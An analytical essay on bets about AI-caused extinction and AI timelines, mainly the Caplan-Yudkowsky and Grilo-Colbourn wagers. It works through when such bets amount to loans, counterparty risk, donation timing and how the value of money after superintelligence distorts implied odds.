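| Way to have $100 more to spend in 2017 | Cost in 2030 if humans survive | Cost if they don't |
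|---|---|---|
| Accept Caplan's bet | $200 | nothing |
| Spend savings that would have earned 2% | $129 | nothing |
| Borrow at 2% | $129 | nothing |
| Borrow at 8% | $272 | nothing |

(All the amounts and rates are after inflation.)

To compare the bet with a loan, let b be the real interest rate on the loan, with everything due in 2030, and let v be what a dollar will be worth to the pessimist then if humanity survives. The expected cost of the bet is (1 − q) × v × 200. The expected cost of the loan is (1 − q) × v × 100(1 + b)^13. Both include the factor (1 − q)v, so it cancels, and the bet is cheaper only if

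(1 + b)^13 > 2,

which means that b must be above 5.5%. The same condition applies to the return on savings. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 99% should therefore make the same choice between the bet and the loan.

The probability cancels on Caplan's side as well. If he had invested the $100 instead, the investment would also have been useless to him after extinction, so he only has to ask whether it would have doubled by 2030 if humanity survived. Caplan likewise calls the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5% a year. He thinks higher rates are very unlikely, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put the real rate on long-term US government debt at 1.6% at the end of 2022. At that rate, $100 would grow to only $123 in 13 years.

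If Caplan can earn 2% on his savings and the pessimist would have to pay 8% for a loan, both gain from a deal at 5.5%, even if they agree exactly about the risk from AI. The economist Scott Sumner commented in 2017 that, apart from getting two prominent intellectuals on record, the bet was just a loan. *Loans are bets on doom* reaches the same conclusion using a promise to repay $200 in ten years for $100 today, which is equivalent to a loan at 7.18% with all the interest paid at the end.

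The economist Robin Hanson had raised this objection years before the bet, when he replied to a similar proposal from Yudkowsky that such bets would only reveal interest rates. In *Betting on bad futures*, a 2012 discussion of Jones's design, Yudkowsky wrote that he had reread the objection, found it close to decisive, and should just have said "Oops". So he probably knew in 2017 that the odds would not measure his fear of extinction.

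Counterparty risk doesn't cancel, at least for Caplan, because a government bond would almost certainly have paid him. If he could earn 2% elsewhere, he had to be at least 65% sure that Yudkowsky would pay up in a world that survived. With Colbourn, the figure is 54%. One commenter on the 2017 post suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor was connected to how seriously he took the danger. Another thought the most important question was whether the two men or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Forgetting is a real possibility when the sum is small. Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* describes a bet, for a bottle of wine, on whether there would be a nuclear exchange within about ten years. The winner had forgotten it until the loser wrote to him, and he remarked that a surprising number of people renege on such bets.

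### When the probability matters again

The extinction probability cancels only if the pessimist has another source of money. Someone with no savings and no access to credit can only take the bet or leave it, so the simple formula applies to them. Even then, an outsider who doesn't know their discount rate can learn little from their choice. A student who expects to be much richer in ten years might discount future money at 10% a year, and would gain from the 2017 terms even without fearing extinction.

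The probability also matters to people who have savings but haven't adjusted their spending to their beliefs. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 60% and has savings that earn 2%. A dollar left alone until 2030 grows to $1.29 but has only a 40% chance of being any use, so it is worth 52 cents in expectation. If a dollar would be about as useful to them then as now, they should be spending more today. Until they do, taking Caplan's $100 is better than doing nothing, since they expect to repay only $80. But withdrawing $100 from their savings is better still, because it costs them $129 if the world survives, rather than $200. Once they have increased their spending enough that an extra dollar is worth the same to them spent now or saved, the bet is a loss.

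A pessimist who has spent their savings, borrowed all they can and still wants more money before the world ends has a reason to accept a bet at a high rate. Their situation would be fairly strong evidence of sincerity, but it would also make them a very risky borrower, since by 2030 they would have nothing left except their future earnings. One participant in *Betting on bad futures* observed that believing the world will end next year is evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan. Collateral would protect the lender, but a pessimist who owns something valuable could often sell it and spend the proceeds without betting.

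Colbourn's bet is odd for anyone with ordinary savings, because few investments earn close to 20% a year after inflation. He may have had other reasons to accept. In 2024 he had already made a much larger bet with the same structure, recorded in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, and he said he wanted to show how serious he was.

### Would sincere pessimists borrow heavily?

Caplan also makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone accepting his terms. He thinks people who took such pessimistic views seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing this.

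He has a point, because the arithmetic that makes his bet unattractive also makes ordinary loans look better. A pessimist who turns him down because a bank loan is cheaper should be interested in taking out that loan. If they put extinction at 50%, they expect to repay only half of what they owe.

To work out how much a pessimist should borrow, suppose a person has to divide their wealth, including future earnings, between the years before 2030 and the years after. They value money on a logarithmic scale and would split it equally if survival were certain. If q is the probability of extinction before 2030, the best share to spend by then is 1/(2 − q). This share rises from 50% when there is no risk of extinction to 67% when the risk is 50%, and to 91% when it is 90%. Even at 90%, the person keeps some money back, because being destitute in a world that survives would be so unpleasant. A commenter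 on *You can't really bet on doom* reasons similarly that someone who sees a 95% chance of the universe vanishing should plan for the other 5%, in which they will want their retirement savings.

People whose wealth is mostly in savings can follow this rule without borrowing. Young people whose wealth is mostly in future wages might need to borrow a lot, which lenders are unlikely to allow. In a reply to *How can I bet on short timelines*, Andy Jones points out that most lenders will offer at most slightly more than the borrower's collateral. Homeowners can borrow more, and Gwern noted in a comment on Econlib that a person who mortgages a house gets the money and can still live there. Another commenter there suggested taking out a large mortgage on remote land, with the principal due at the end, and found it odd that survivalists don't carry more debt.

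A pessimist may also have little use for the money. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo saw about a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 when he started the discussion in *How can I bet on short timelines*. He wrote that money was valuable to him only before that point, and that small amounts wouldn't help him much even then. He lacked knowledge and capable people to help, and didn't think he could buy either. He also claimed that a low-interest loan would beat any prepaid bet, however good the odds. That was true of the terms people were offering, but a bet that required him to repay $110 would beat a loan that required him to repay $130.

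Kokotajlo is a partial counterexample to Caplan. He has said that, because of his beliefs about AI, his family hadn't paid off its student loans and he had financed a car over as long a period as possible when he could have paid cash. He described these as easy steps and had not looked into serious borrowing. His behaviour had changed in the direction Caplan's argument predicts, but much less than "massively".

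*You can't really bet on doom* cites research finding that people who know they will die soon change their non-medical spending surprisingly little, apart from moderate effects on donations, investment and running down wealth. If so, whether someone splurges is a poor test of whether they believe the end is near. The comparison is imperfect, because a dying person may be too ill to enjoy the money and may want to leave it to their children. Neither reason applies in the same way to a healthy person who expects everyone to die. Still, in saying "obviously", Caplan assumes that people act on beliefs about death much more consistently than they seem to.

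The essay gives more weight to social pressure, since anyone who spends their whole pension on a last trip around the world will find it harder to persuade officials and donors to take AI risk seriously. Timing is also a risk. A pessimist who takes out a loan due in 2030 could be bankrupt for two years if the catastrophe comes in 2032. The essay suggests checking whether pessimists devote time and money to preventing the disaster. It finds that many prominent ones do, but concedes that they may not be typical.

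So Caplan's challenge is strongest against someone who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years, has good credit and mainly wants to enjoy life. A person who puts the risk at 20% and spends their career trying to reduce it has much less reason to borrow.

### Other ways to bet on extinction

The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen has proposed that pessimists bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres, a federal AI safety law or a meaningful agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. A pessimist would bet that the policy passes. They would win money if it does, when they expect to live longer, and lose money if it doesn't, when they expect to have less time to use it. Money is therefore worth more to them if they win than if they lose. The other side doesn't need any view about extinction.

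Suppose a pessimist thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and that humanity has a 90% chance of survival with it and a 50% chance without it. They are considering a ticket that pays $1 if the moratorium passes, and money is useful to them only if they survive. The most they should pay is the chance that the moratorium passed, given that humanity survived:

(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.17.

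The pessimist should pay up to 17 cents for a ticket that an ordinary bettor with the same forecast would value at 10 cents. This gives them a reason to bet, which the prepaid design often does not. The overall level of risk still cancels out, so survival chances of 45% and 25% would also give a price of 17 cents. Because the price depends on both how much the pessimist thinks the moratorium would help and how likely they think it is to pass, an observer who saw them pay 15 cents couldn't separate the two beliefs.

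Replies to Lermen raised further problems. If someone wants money to reduce the risk from AI, an excellent policy might make that money less useful, because the danger would have passed. The money might be most useful when a policy barely succeeds or barely fails, so it is hard to know which side to take. The bet also ties up funds that the pessimist could spend on campaigning, and rewards whoever takes the other side if the moratorium fails.

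A small bet from 2008 depends more directly on whether AI is dangerous. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post, "entirelyuseless", reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligence with the wrong goals and the world is not destroyed. Yudkowsky would have to repay an ordinary loan in every future that humanity survives, but he owes this money only in those that contain such a machine. Compared with spending $10 of savings that would have earned 2% a year for twenty years, the bet is a better deal for Yudkowsky if he thinks such a machine will exist in fewer than about 1.5% of the surviving futures. He could believe that because he thinks the machine would kill everyone, or because he thinks nobody will build it. The commenter saw this weakness and said the main issue was whether any superintelligence would arrive at all.

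*Betting on AI risk* draws ideas from financial markets, including a "doom swap" and an open-ended catastrophe bond. Buyers of an ordinary catastrophe bond earn high interest, but if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes, they lose their money and the insurer that issued the bond uses it to pay claims. After extinction there would be no insurer and no claims, so such a bond suits disasters that most people survive.

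Kokotajlo suggested a trade that involves no money. He would ask capable people who expected AI to develop more slowly to act for five years as if he were right, and in return he would act as if they were right from then on. As in a prepaid bet, the pessimist would collect first. It would be hard to enforce his half of the trade, or even to check that he was keeping to it. But he couldn't borrow five years of researchers' effort on better terms elsewhere, as he might with money, and his willingness to trade would depend on when he thought that effort would matter most.

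## The Grilo-Colbourn bet and the value of donating now

Colbourn made an earlier and much larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the ways of giving that do the most good per dollar. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global halt to developing the most powerful AI, and Colbourn promised to repay twice that sum if he was still alive at the end of 2027. Because the money went to PauseAI rather than to Colbourn, both men had to judge how much good a donation does now compared with a larger one later, as well as the risk of extinction.

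### The terms

Grilo published the terms in June 2024 in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, increased in line with US consumer prices since April 2024. Grilo will decide in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to an organisation. He prefers an organisation, because he would lose 10% to tax if he took it himself. If he can't decide, for instance because he has died, the money goes to the last organisation he named, which in 2024 was The Humane League, a charity that campaigns for farmed animals.

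Despite the title, the repayment clause doesn't mention AI. Colbourn would owe nothing if an asteroid killed everyone, and the full sum if a disaster killed nearly everyone but spared one of his heirs. Nobody holds any money in the meantime.

### Why Grilo needs only a 60% chance of being paid

Grilo had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He estimated the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year over the next decade. Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence would arrive within five years and had roughly a 90% chance of ending in doom. Grilo saw this disagreement as a way to raise more money for animals.

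Grilo compares the repayment with what his money would earn in a fund that tracks global stocks. These stocks returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022, and he counts 3.67 years from the start of June 2024 to the end of January 2028. Each euro in the fund would grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or 1.20. The bet would multiply it by 2, so he breaks even if he expects to receive 1.20/2, or 60%, of the repayment. As in Caplan's bets, the risk of extinction hardly affects this threshold. He mainly has to judge whether Colbourn will pay.

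The threshold depends on the return. Grilo later suggested stocks might grow by around 10% a year over the following five years. At that rate, a euro would grow by a factor of 1.42, and he would need a 71% chance of being paid.

He expected to receive about 90% of the possible benefit, and estimated that the bet would add $8,720 to his donations. He thought campaigns could use that money to improve about 71,500 years of chickens' lives. These estimates are somewhat too high because they subtract the €10,000 he gave up but not what it would have earned. By 2028, it would have grown to about €12,000. The expected repayment of €18,000 therefore adds about €6,000, or $6,600 at his exchange rate, which on his assumptions would improve about 54,000 years of chickens' lives.

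On the other hand, his figures include no value for PauseAI's work. If he thought a euro for PauseAI did a fifth as much good as a euro for animals in 2028, his threshold would fall from 60% to 50%.

### When a donor should wait

Grilo also had to consider whether his donations would do less good in 2028. He relied on the view of Lewis Bollard, who ran farm animal grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Bollard expected the good done by an extra dollar to fall only slightly, if at all, through January 2028.

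The general rule compares the growth of money with the change in what a donation achieves. Let k be the good that a euro does today divided by the good it would do at settlement if humanity survives. Let g be the factor by which a euro would grow in the meantime, and q the probability of extinction before then. A donor should give today rather than invest and give later if

k > (1 − q)g.

In the comments on his announcement, Grilo states the same rule in words and adds that donors should move money between years until neither option is better. By his own figures, k is about 1, g is 1.20 and q is almost zero, so he should wait.

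For the person waiting to be repaid, the bet is an investment that returns twice the stake if the other person keeps their promise. If animal charities could do 1.5 times as much good with a euro in 2024 as in 2028, Grilo's best alternative would have been to donate immediately. He would then have needed a 75% chance of being repaid (1.5 / 2) for the bet to do as much good as donating in 2024.

### Why Colbourn accepted

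Before they agreed on the terms, Colbourn explained to Grilo that he thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 had a much greater expected value than $19,000 for PauseAI at the end of 2027. He has also said that he saw about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay because of doom.

The first claim could mean two things. If Colbourn was accounting for the chance that everyone would be dead by 2028, $19,000 then was worth only about $9,500 to him in expectation, so he could prefer $10,000 in 2024 even if a dollar would be equally useful in both years. If he was assuming survival, he was making the much stronger claim that early money for PauseAI does at least 1.9 times as much good as late money.

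In a 2026 appeal, PauseAI argues that a movement can use a political opportunity only if it has already built its capacity, which is a reason to donate early. But the group also reports that its funds will last only until October of that year. A donation that keeps an organisation from closing could do more good than one that helped it grow two years earlier. So the appeal supports giving before a crisis, but it doesn't show that 2024 was a better year to give than 2026.

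Colbourn holds cryptocurrency and shares in start-ups, which he expected to more than double in value by 2028 if humanity survived. High returns are normally a reason to delay giving. With a 50% chance of survival, he should give now under the rule only if k is above 1 when his investments would double, or above 1.5 when they would triple. The bet let him fund PauseAI immediately without selling anything.

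Whether the bet is better for Colbourn than selling investments depends only on their returns. If he sells €10,000 of investments and gives the money to PauseAI, he loses what they would have grown to. If he takes the bet, he loses €20,000. He bears either cost only if humanity survives, so the probability of extinction doesn't affect the comparison, and the bet is cheaper only if his investments would more than double. That requires a return of about 21% a year after inflation, while Grilo expected 5% from global stocks.

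### Would a loan have been cheaper?

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, called it a bad bet for Colbourn by Colbourn's own standards. Even at a high interest rate, Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Stein-Perlman argued that the market for four-year personal loans was in effect the market for this bet, and that it offered much better terms than repaying double. Another reader suggested a loan secured on Colbourn's house.

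Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him. He had tried to get a mortgage and failed because he had no stable income, only irregular rent from the house, and he said lenders didn't care how much property an applicant had. He could borrow through Aave, an online service that lends against cryptocurrency, and he already had a loan there at about 10% interest. But the rate wasn't fixed, and he feared it might rise above 15%. He also risked losing the cryptocurrency he had pledged.

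His reply rules out the bank loan but not the Aave loan. Over 3.67 years, a €10,000 Aave loan would grow to about €14,200 at 10% a year, or €16,700 at 15%. He owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. The loan is cheaper at either rate, and inflation would widen the difference because it raises only what he owes Grilo.

The bet does have one financial advantage over such a loan. Stein-Perlman also suggested that a person with €20,000 of investments could sell them, give half the money away, and invest the rest along with €10,000 of borrowed money, so that they would again hold €20,000 of investments. Colbourn pointed out that a 50% fall in prices would then trigger a margin call, in which the lender demands more security or sells the investments. Grilo can't do either, so if Colbourn's cryptocurrency halved in 2025 and recovered by 2027, he could wait for the recovery. That protection is worth something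 to a person with volatile investments, though perhaps not an extra 11 percentage points a year.

Grilo thought people should borrow from banks until the terms of the next loan were as bad as those of the available bets, and then use both. That justifies the bet for someone who has reached their borrowing limit, but Colbourn had said he could extend his loan with Aave.

Colbourn could reasonably have accepted the bet if he expected his investments to more than double and had no cheaper way to borrow, so one commenter went too far in claiming that no beliefs could make it rational for him. But as Stein-Perlman observed, someone in that position is really betting on high returns rather than on doom.

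Colbourn might also have found better terms. At least five people who read the announcement offered to bet against him as Grilo had, one of them for six-figure sums. Before that, he had spent nearly a year offering on X to double people's money over five years, at a cost to him of about 15% a year. He was willing to go up to $250,000, but only one person had accepted, putting in about $30. People on the forum may have trusted him more than strangers on X did, or Grilo's example may have reassured them.

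### Securing the repayment

Grilo's bet depends on Colbourn being honest and having €20,000 in January 2028. The second condition matters because, as *Loans are bets on doom* points out, a borrower who owes everything at the end may return nothing if he defaults, whereas one who pays in instalments will already have returned part of the money.

Before the bet, Colbourn told Grilo that he expected to be worth between about $500,000 and $100 million in 2027 if AI caused no upheaval. He rarely held much cash. Even at the bottom of that range he could afford the repayment, so the larger risk is probably that he chooses not to repay.

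One commenter argued that someone who thinks the world is nearly certain to end should default, spend the money on preventing that outcome, and worry about their reputation only in the unlikely event of survival. Colbourn replied that he put the probability of doom at perhaps 60%, and that taking from others for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger from AI. He said he valued his public reputation more than the sums he was betting.

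Grilo was reassured by Colbourn's altruistic motives. He also considered that Colbourn might keep the money to fight AI risk, but expected the world of 2028 to look about as dangerous as the world of 2024, in which case Colbourn would be no more desperate than before. Grilo is predicting Colbourn's behaviour from a forecast that Colbourn disagrees with. If AI looks much more threatening in January 2028, when Colbourn owes Grilo the money, Colbourn may believe that €20,000 for PauseAI could do more good than ever before.

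Colbourn looked for ways to guarantee payment on larger bets:

- He could pledge his rental house as collateral, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.
- He could put the money in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it until settlement. Both sides would have to trust the third party, and Colbourn preferred to hold cryptocurrency.
- He could lock cryptocurrency in a smart contract, a program that pays out automatically. It would have to hold far more than the debt in case prices fell, and he couldn't use that money for anything else.

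A reader with some knowledge of the law raised another problem with the house. A court might treat the bet as an ordinary loan secured on property, in which case the lender could be breaking mortgage rules or charging an illegally high interest rate. Forcing the sale of someone's home is also hard in many places.

Yudkowsky had objected to escrow in an earlier exchange with Colbourn, arguing that anyone who can lock up twice the sum they receive could already make the donation themselves. A commenter on Grilo's announcement repeated the argument. Colbourn replied that he would get back whatever the escrow held beyond the debt, and that he planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, since he saw about a 50% chance that humanity would survive the next five years.

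The table tests the objection on a person who starts with €20,000 and wants PauseAI to receive €10,000. It shows how much they have left, in 2024 prices, in January 2028 if humanity survives. The Aave row ignores inflation, which makes the loan look slightly worse than it is.

| What they do | Left if investments gain 20% | Left if investments triple |
|---|---|---|
| Donate half of their own money | €12,000 | €30,000 |
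| Bet without security | €4,000 | €40,000 |
| Bet and lock up €20,000 of investments | €4,000 | €40,000 |
| Bet and lock up €20,000 in cash | nothing | nothing |
| Borrow from Aave at 10% | €9,800 | €45,800 |

Yudkowsky's argument is decisive if the escrow holds cash, because the person gives up everything and gains nothing they couldn't have had for less money. If the escrow holds investments, locking them up costs nothing extra, and the bet is better than a plain donation once the investments have more than doubled in value. A house is similar, since its owner can keep collecting rent. But the assets Colbourn most wanted to keep could lose most of their value, so a careful lender would ask for far more than €20,000 worth.

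### Betting at a loss for publicity

Colbourn said his main motive was to put his money where his mouth was. He openly wanted the bet to draw attention, which he hoped would persuade at least one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He thought a small bet wouldn't have the same effect, because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one.

The publicity doesn't have to be worth much to explain his choice. The bet costs him about €5,800 more than a loan at 10%, but only if humanity survives. He puts the chance of that at 50%, so the expected extra cost is about €2,900. A campaigner could easily spend that much on advertising and reach fewer people than a discussion with more than 50 comments.

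He had hoped to bet against an "effective accelerationist", someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible and dismisses the danger. He thought a bet with someone in his own community sent a weaker signal, since many people there already worried about AI but thought the risk was smaller than he did.

One commenter thought it was slightly bad for people to make losing bets in public for the sake of their cause while presenting them as tests of belief. A second agreed that this makes bets a worse guide to what people really think. Colbourn denied expecting to lose money, since he might never have to repay and his investments might more than double. But this doesn't answer the objection, because an observer would still have to separate his fear of extinction from his optimism about cryptocurrency.

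*Should you announce your bets publicly?* makes the general case. One of its examples is a seven-year loan at 15% a year, which the two parties presented as a bet on AI timelines. The borrower could probably have found a cheaper loan, and the lender earned far more than the market rate, so the essay concludes that we can't infer anything about the lender's beliefs from their acceptance. A 2023 bet is a starker example. When a bitcoin cost about $30,000, the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan agreed to pay $1 million for one in 90 days. If he had expected the price to pass $1 million, he could have bought more than 30 bitcoins with the same money.

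The essay warns that public betting could become a contest in which people take the richest bettor most seriously and treat losses as a business expense. It recommends anonymous bets judged by a trusted third party.

Anonymity would remove the motive to show off, but it would also have removed Colbourn's main reason to bet and Grilo's best protection. Grilo has no collateral and can't be sure a court would help him, so he depends on hundreds of people knowing what Colbourn owes.

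### What the bet says about Colbourn's forecast

Suppose an outsider knows only that Colbourn accepted the terms. Compared with doing nothing, he gains €10,000 for PauseAI now and loses €20,000 later if humanity survives. If he would otherwise have given the later money to PauseAI, he breaks even when k = 2(1 − q), or

q = 1 − k/2.

Publicity has a similar effect. In the last column of the table, it is worth as much to him as another €3,000 for PauseAI in 2024.

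| Good done by a euro in 2024 compared with 2028 (k) | Extinction probability needed | If publicity is worth €3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 1.25 | 38% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 3% |
| 1.9 | 5% | none |
| 2 or more | none | none |

If the stronger reading of his remark about $10,000 and $19,000 is right, k is at least 1.9, and he could have accepted the bet while thinking extinction by 2028 was very unlikely. If the weaker reading is right, k could be near 1, and his acceptance suggests he put the probability of extinction at about 50%, before accounting for publicity. An outsider can't tell from the terms which reading is right.

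The size of the bet is only weak evidence of sincerity, because a repayment of €20,000 is about 4% of the lowest net worth he predicted for 2027 and a much smaller share of the amounts he hoped for. His willingness to risk $250,000, and to sell the house if necessary, was stronger evidence, but it isn't enough to infer a specific probability.

Colbourn's own statements are much better evidence. He told readers he saw about a 50% chance of doom before he had to repay, and Grilo understood his median date for extinction to be slightly after January 2028. At exactly 50%, he would break even in expectation, before counting interest or any difference in how useful the money is. Grilo concluded that Colbourn expected to lose a little money.

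### Agreements and forecasts since 2024

Colbourn has since made at least two more agreements of this kind, including the $250 bet with Caplan, whom he had tried to interest in 2024. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes the larger one, in which the forum user bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American organisation. In return, Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion people were alive on each date.

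The total repayment is 1.5 times the donation, compared with 2 times for Grilo. But Colbourn has to pay sooner, so the yearly cost is again about 21%. The offers that followed the first bet don't seem to have got him a lower rate.

The agreement addresses some of the earlier problems. The two men wrote it as a conditional gift rather than a wager, hoping a court would be more likely to enforce it, although bruce warns that this is far from guaranteed. The billion-person threshold releases Colbourn even if a catastrophe leaves some survivors, whereas Grilo's terms might not. The two instalments give the lender some money back early and a first sign of whether the rest will follow. The first instalment was due in July 2026, but neither man appears to have said publicly whether Colbourn paid it.

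bruce also suggests promising shares in an index fund instead of cash. If Grilo had lent one share and Colbourn had promised two, the return on stocks would no longer matter to Grilo, who would need a 50% chance of being paid whatever the market did. The cost to Colbourn would also be clearer. If he owned any shares in the same fund, he would always do better to sell one and donate the proceeds than to promise two.

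In January 2026, *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving that year at 10%. Colbourn argued that governments should treat a 10% chance as the deadline for a treaty against superintelligence, rather than wait until the chance reaches 50%. If he still thought AGI would have a 90% chance of causing doom, its possible arrival in 2026 would add only 9 percentage points to the chance of extinction. To believe then that he had an even chance of never repaying Grilo, he would have had to get the other 41 points mainly from the chance that AGI would arrive in 2027 and kill everyone before the end of that year.

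## Offers to bet on superintelligence and automated engineers

In early 2025 Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligence would not arrive by the end of 2028, and nobody accepted in the discussions that followed. Later that year a forum user named Ryan, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offered him a prepaid bet on automated software engineers, which Grilo turned down. Those who refused these offers gave reasons that had little to do with how soon they expected the technology.

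### Grilo's terms

Grilo attached his offer to a summary of a survey of AI researchers. According to the summary, the median expert thought AI had a 20% chance of being able to automate every occupation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He wanted to bet against people who expected it much sooner.

His terms depend on a question about superintelligent AI on the forecasting site Metaculus:

- If Metaculus resolves the question unambiguously by the end of 2028, Grilo pays $10,000 in the following month.
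- If the question is still open then, the other person pays Grilo $10,000 in January 2029.
- If Metaculus declares the result ambiguous, nobody pays.

Both sums rise with US consumer prices from January 2025, and Grilo planned to give any winnings to animal welfare groups. Nobody sets money aside, so interest doesn't matter and the break-even probability is 50%.

Grilo listed two conditions under which someone whose median date was the end of 2028 would expect to break even. Both sides must be equally likely to pay if they lose, and a donated dollar must do as much good after a win as after a loss. If either condition failed, he was willing to choose a later date.

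He tested the first condition with an example. Someone who gives superintelligence a 60% chance, and thinks Grilo would pay in 80% of those cases, has a 48% chance of collecting and a 40% chance of paying. They still expect to gain $800.

The Metaculus question adds a similar risk. It concerns the time between "weak" artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and one commenter feared that the loose definition of weak AGI would make the answer ambiguous even if superintelligence plainly existed. Grilo replied that an ambiguous result was neutral because no money would change hands. But an ambiguous result would mostly cancel bets that the believer was about to win. If the person in his example also sees a one-in-five chance that Metaculus will call the result ambiguous if superintelligence arrives, their chance of collecting falls to about 38%, and they now expect to lose $160.

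### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Kokotajlo rejected the second condition. He said he valued dollars after an announcement of superintelligence much less than dollars before it, perhaps orders of magnitude less. He compared the offer to a bet on the US government announcing that a nuclear war was under way and telling everyone to take shelter. Even if he thought this 60% likely, he would hardly care about receiving $10,000 moments later.

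This is the state-dependent value of money, and it changes what an observer can learn from the odds. Let p be the believer's probability for the event, v1 the value of a dollar to them if it happens, and v0 the value if it doesn't. They risk S to win W, so they break even when

p × W × v1 = (1 − p) × S × v0,

which gives

S/W = p·v1/((1 − p)·v0).

The left side is the most the believer will risk for each dollar of winnings. An observer who treats it as p/(1 − p), the ordinary odds of the event, assumes that v1 and v0 are equal. If someone thinks the event is 50% likely but that money would be worth half as much if it happened, the ratio is 1/2 and they bet as if the event were 33% likely.

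| Value of a dollar after superintelligence, compared with no superintelligence | Someone at 50% bets as if at | Someone at 80% bets as if at | Probability needed for Grilo's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| A half | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| A tenth | 9% | 29% | 91% |
| A hundredth | 1% | 4% | 99% |

Kokotajlo concluded that no bet of this kind could be rational for both of them. This is true at even odds, but other odds might work. Suppose he puts superintelligence at 50% and values money after it arrives at a hundredth of what it is worth to him now, while Grilo puts it at 0.1% and values money equally whether or not it arrives. Kokotajlo could risk $50 to win $10,000, and both would expect to gain. But Grilo would be risking $10,000 to win $50, which is hardly worth the effort of arranging the bet.

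### Do funders even out the value of money?

Grilo accepted that money would buy less personal welfare after superintelligence, since people would probably be richer, but not that it would do less good as a donation. He had already argued that donors should move money between years until giving in either year did equal good, and he thought they should do the same across possible outcomes. He argued that anyone who disagreed should be able to point to decisions that large funders such as Open Philanthropy were getting wrong.

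Kokotajlo replied that altruistic markets are extremely far from efficient. Another commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy lacked the capacity to make enough technical AI grants, which would leave good opportunities for other donors now. Grilo preferred to compare the period after superintelligence with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when people could still reduce the danger. Kokotajlo thought that by the time Metaculus was convinced, people would already have made most of the important decisions about AI safety.

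Grilo's argument has a weakness even if every funder is perfectly efficient. A funder who saves a million dollars until 2029 will have it whether or not superintelligence has arrived, so saving can't move money from one outcome to the other. Ignoring investment returns, an efficient funder saves until a dollar today does as much good as a saved dollar does on average across the two outcomes, which is p·v1 + (1 − p)·v0. If p is 50% and a dollar today does 1 unit of good, this condition holds when v1 and v0 are both 1, but also when they are 0.5 and 1.5.

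To make v1 and v0 equal, the funder would need something that pays more if superintelligence doesn't arrive, as Grilo's side of his own bet does. So a funder who shared Kokotajlo's view of money might want to bet against superintelligence as a hedge, even while thinking it quite likely.

Grilo suspected that people were turning him down because they didn't believe in short timelines. The table gives a reason to doubt this, at least for people who value money as Kokotajlo does, because they could be 90% sure and still sensibly refuse. The commenter Vojta suggested a better test for those who expect superintelligence to go badly. Grilo would pay $10,000 at once and, if the question was still open in January 2029, get it back with a premium, much as in the prepaid bets on extinction. Vojta would not promise to repay double, but would start considering the bet at one and a half times the original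 sum. Over four years, that repayment works out to about 11% a year, compared with 19% for double.

### $50,000 now or $75,000 in 2031

Greenblatt's offer had the same structure. Grilo would pay him $50,000 immediately. If AI systems still couldn't automate the work of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031, Greenblatt would pay back $75,000. Credible reports from inside AI companies, or tests of publicly available systems, would settle the bet. The engineer's job had to be one that didn't depend on vision, and it was defined as it existed in 2025 so that it couldn't shrink over time to whatever AI was unable to do.

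He showed how he had reached the figure:

$50,000 × (1 + 1/5) × 1.045^5.5 ≈ $76,400,

which he rounded down to $75,000. The last factor is five and a half years of interest at 4.5%. The extra fifth is Grilo's reward for the risk of losing everything, and it would let him break even at a 1 in 6 chance of automation. After rounding, the break-even chance is about 15%.

Grilo said he would want a higher rate, since he expected stocks to return perhaps 10% a year.

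| Return Grilo could get elsewhere | What $50,000 would become | Highest chance of automation at which he breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $63,700 | 15% |
| 5% | $65,400 | 13% |
| 7% | $72,500 | 3% |
| 10% | $84,500 | none |

If his investments returned 10% a year, Grilo would lose about $9,500 by accepting, even if he was certain that AI would fall short. He would break even at a return of about 7.7%. Greenblatt's terms also didn't adjust the $75,000 for inflation, whereas the 5% historical return on stocks that Grilo had used with Colbourn was after inflation. With 2.5% annual inflation, a 5% real return is close to that break-even rate, so Grilo didn't need an optimistic forecast for stocks to find the offer unattractive.

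Changing the repayment would help only if they disagreed enough about AI. If Greenblatt counts interest at 4.5% and Grilo at 10%, some repayment suits both only when Greenblatt's probability that AI falls short is less than

(1.045/1.10)^5.5 = 0.75

times Grilo's. If Grilo thought automation 20% likely, Greenblatt would have to think it more than 40% likely.

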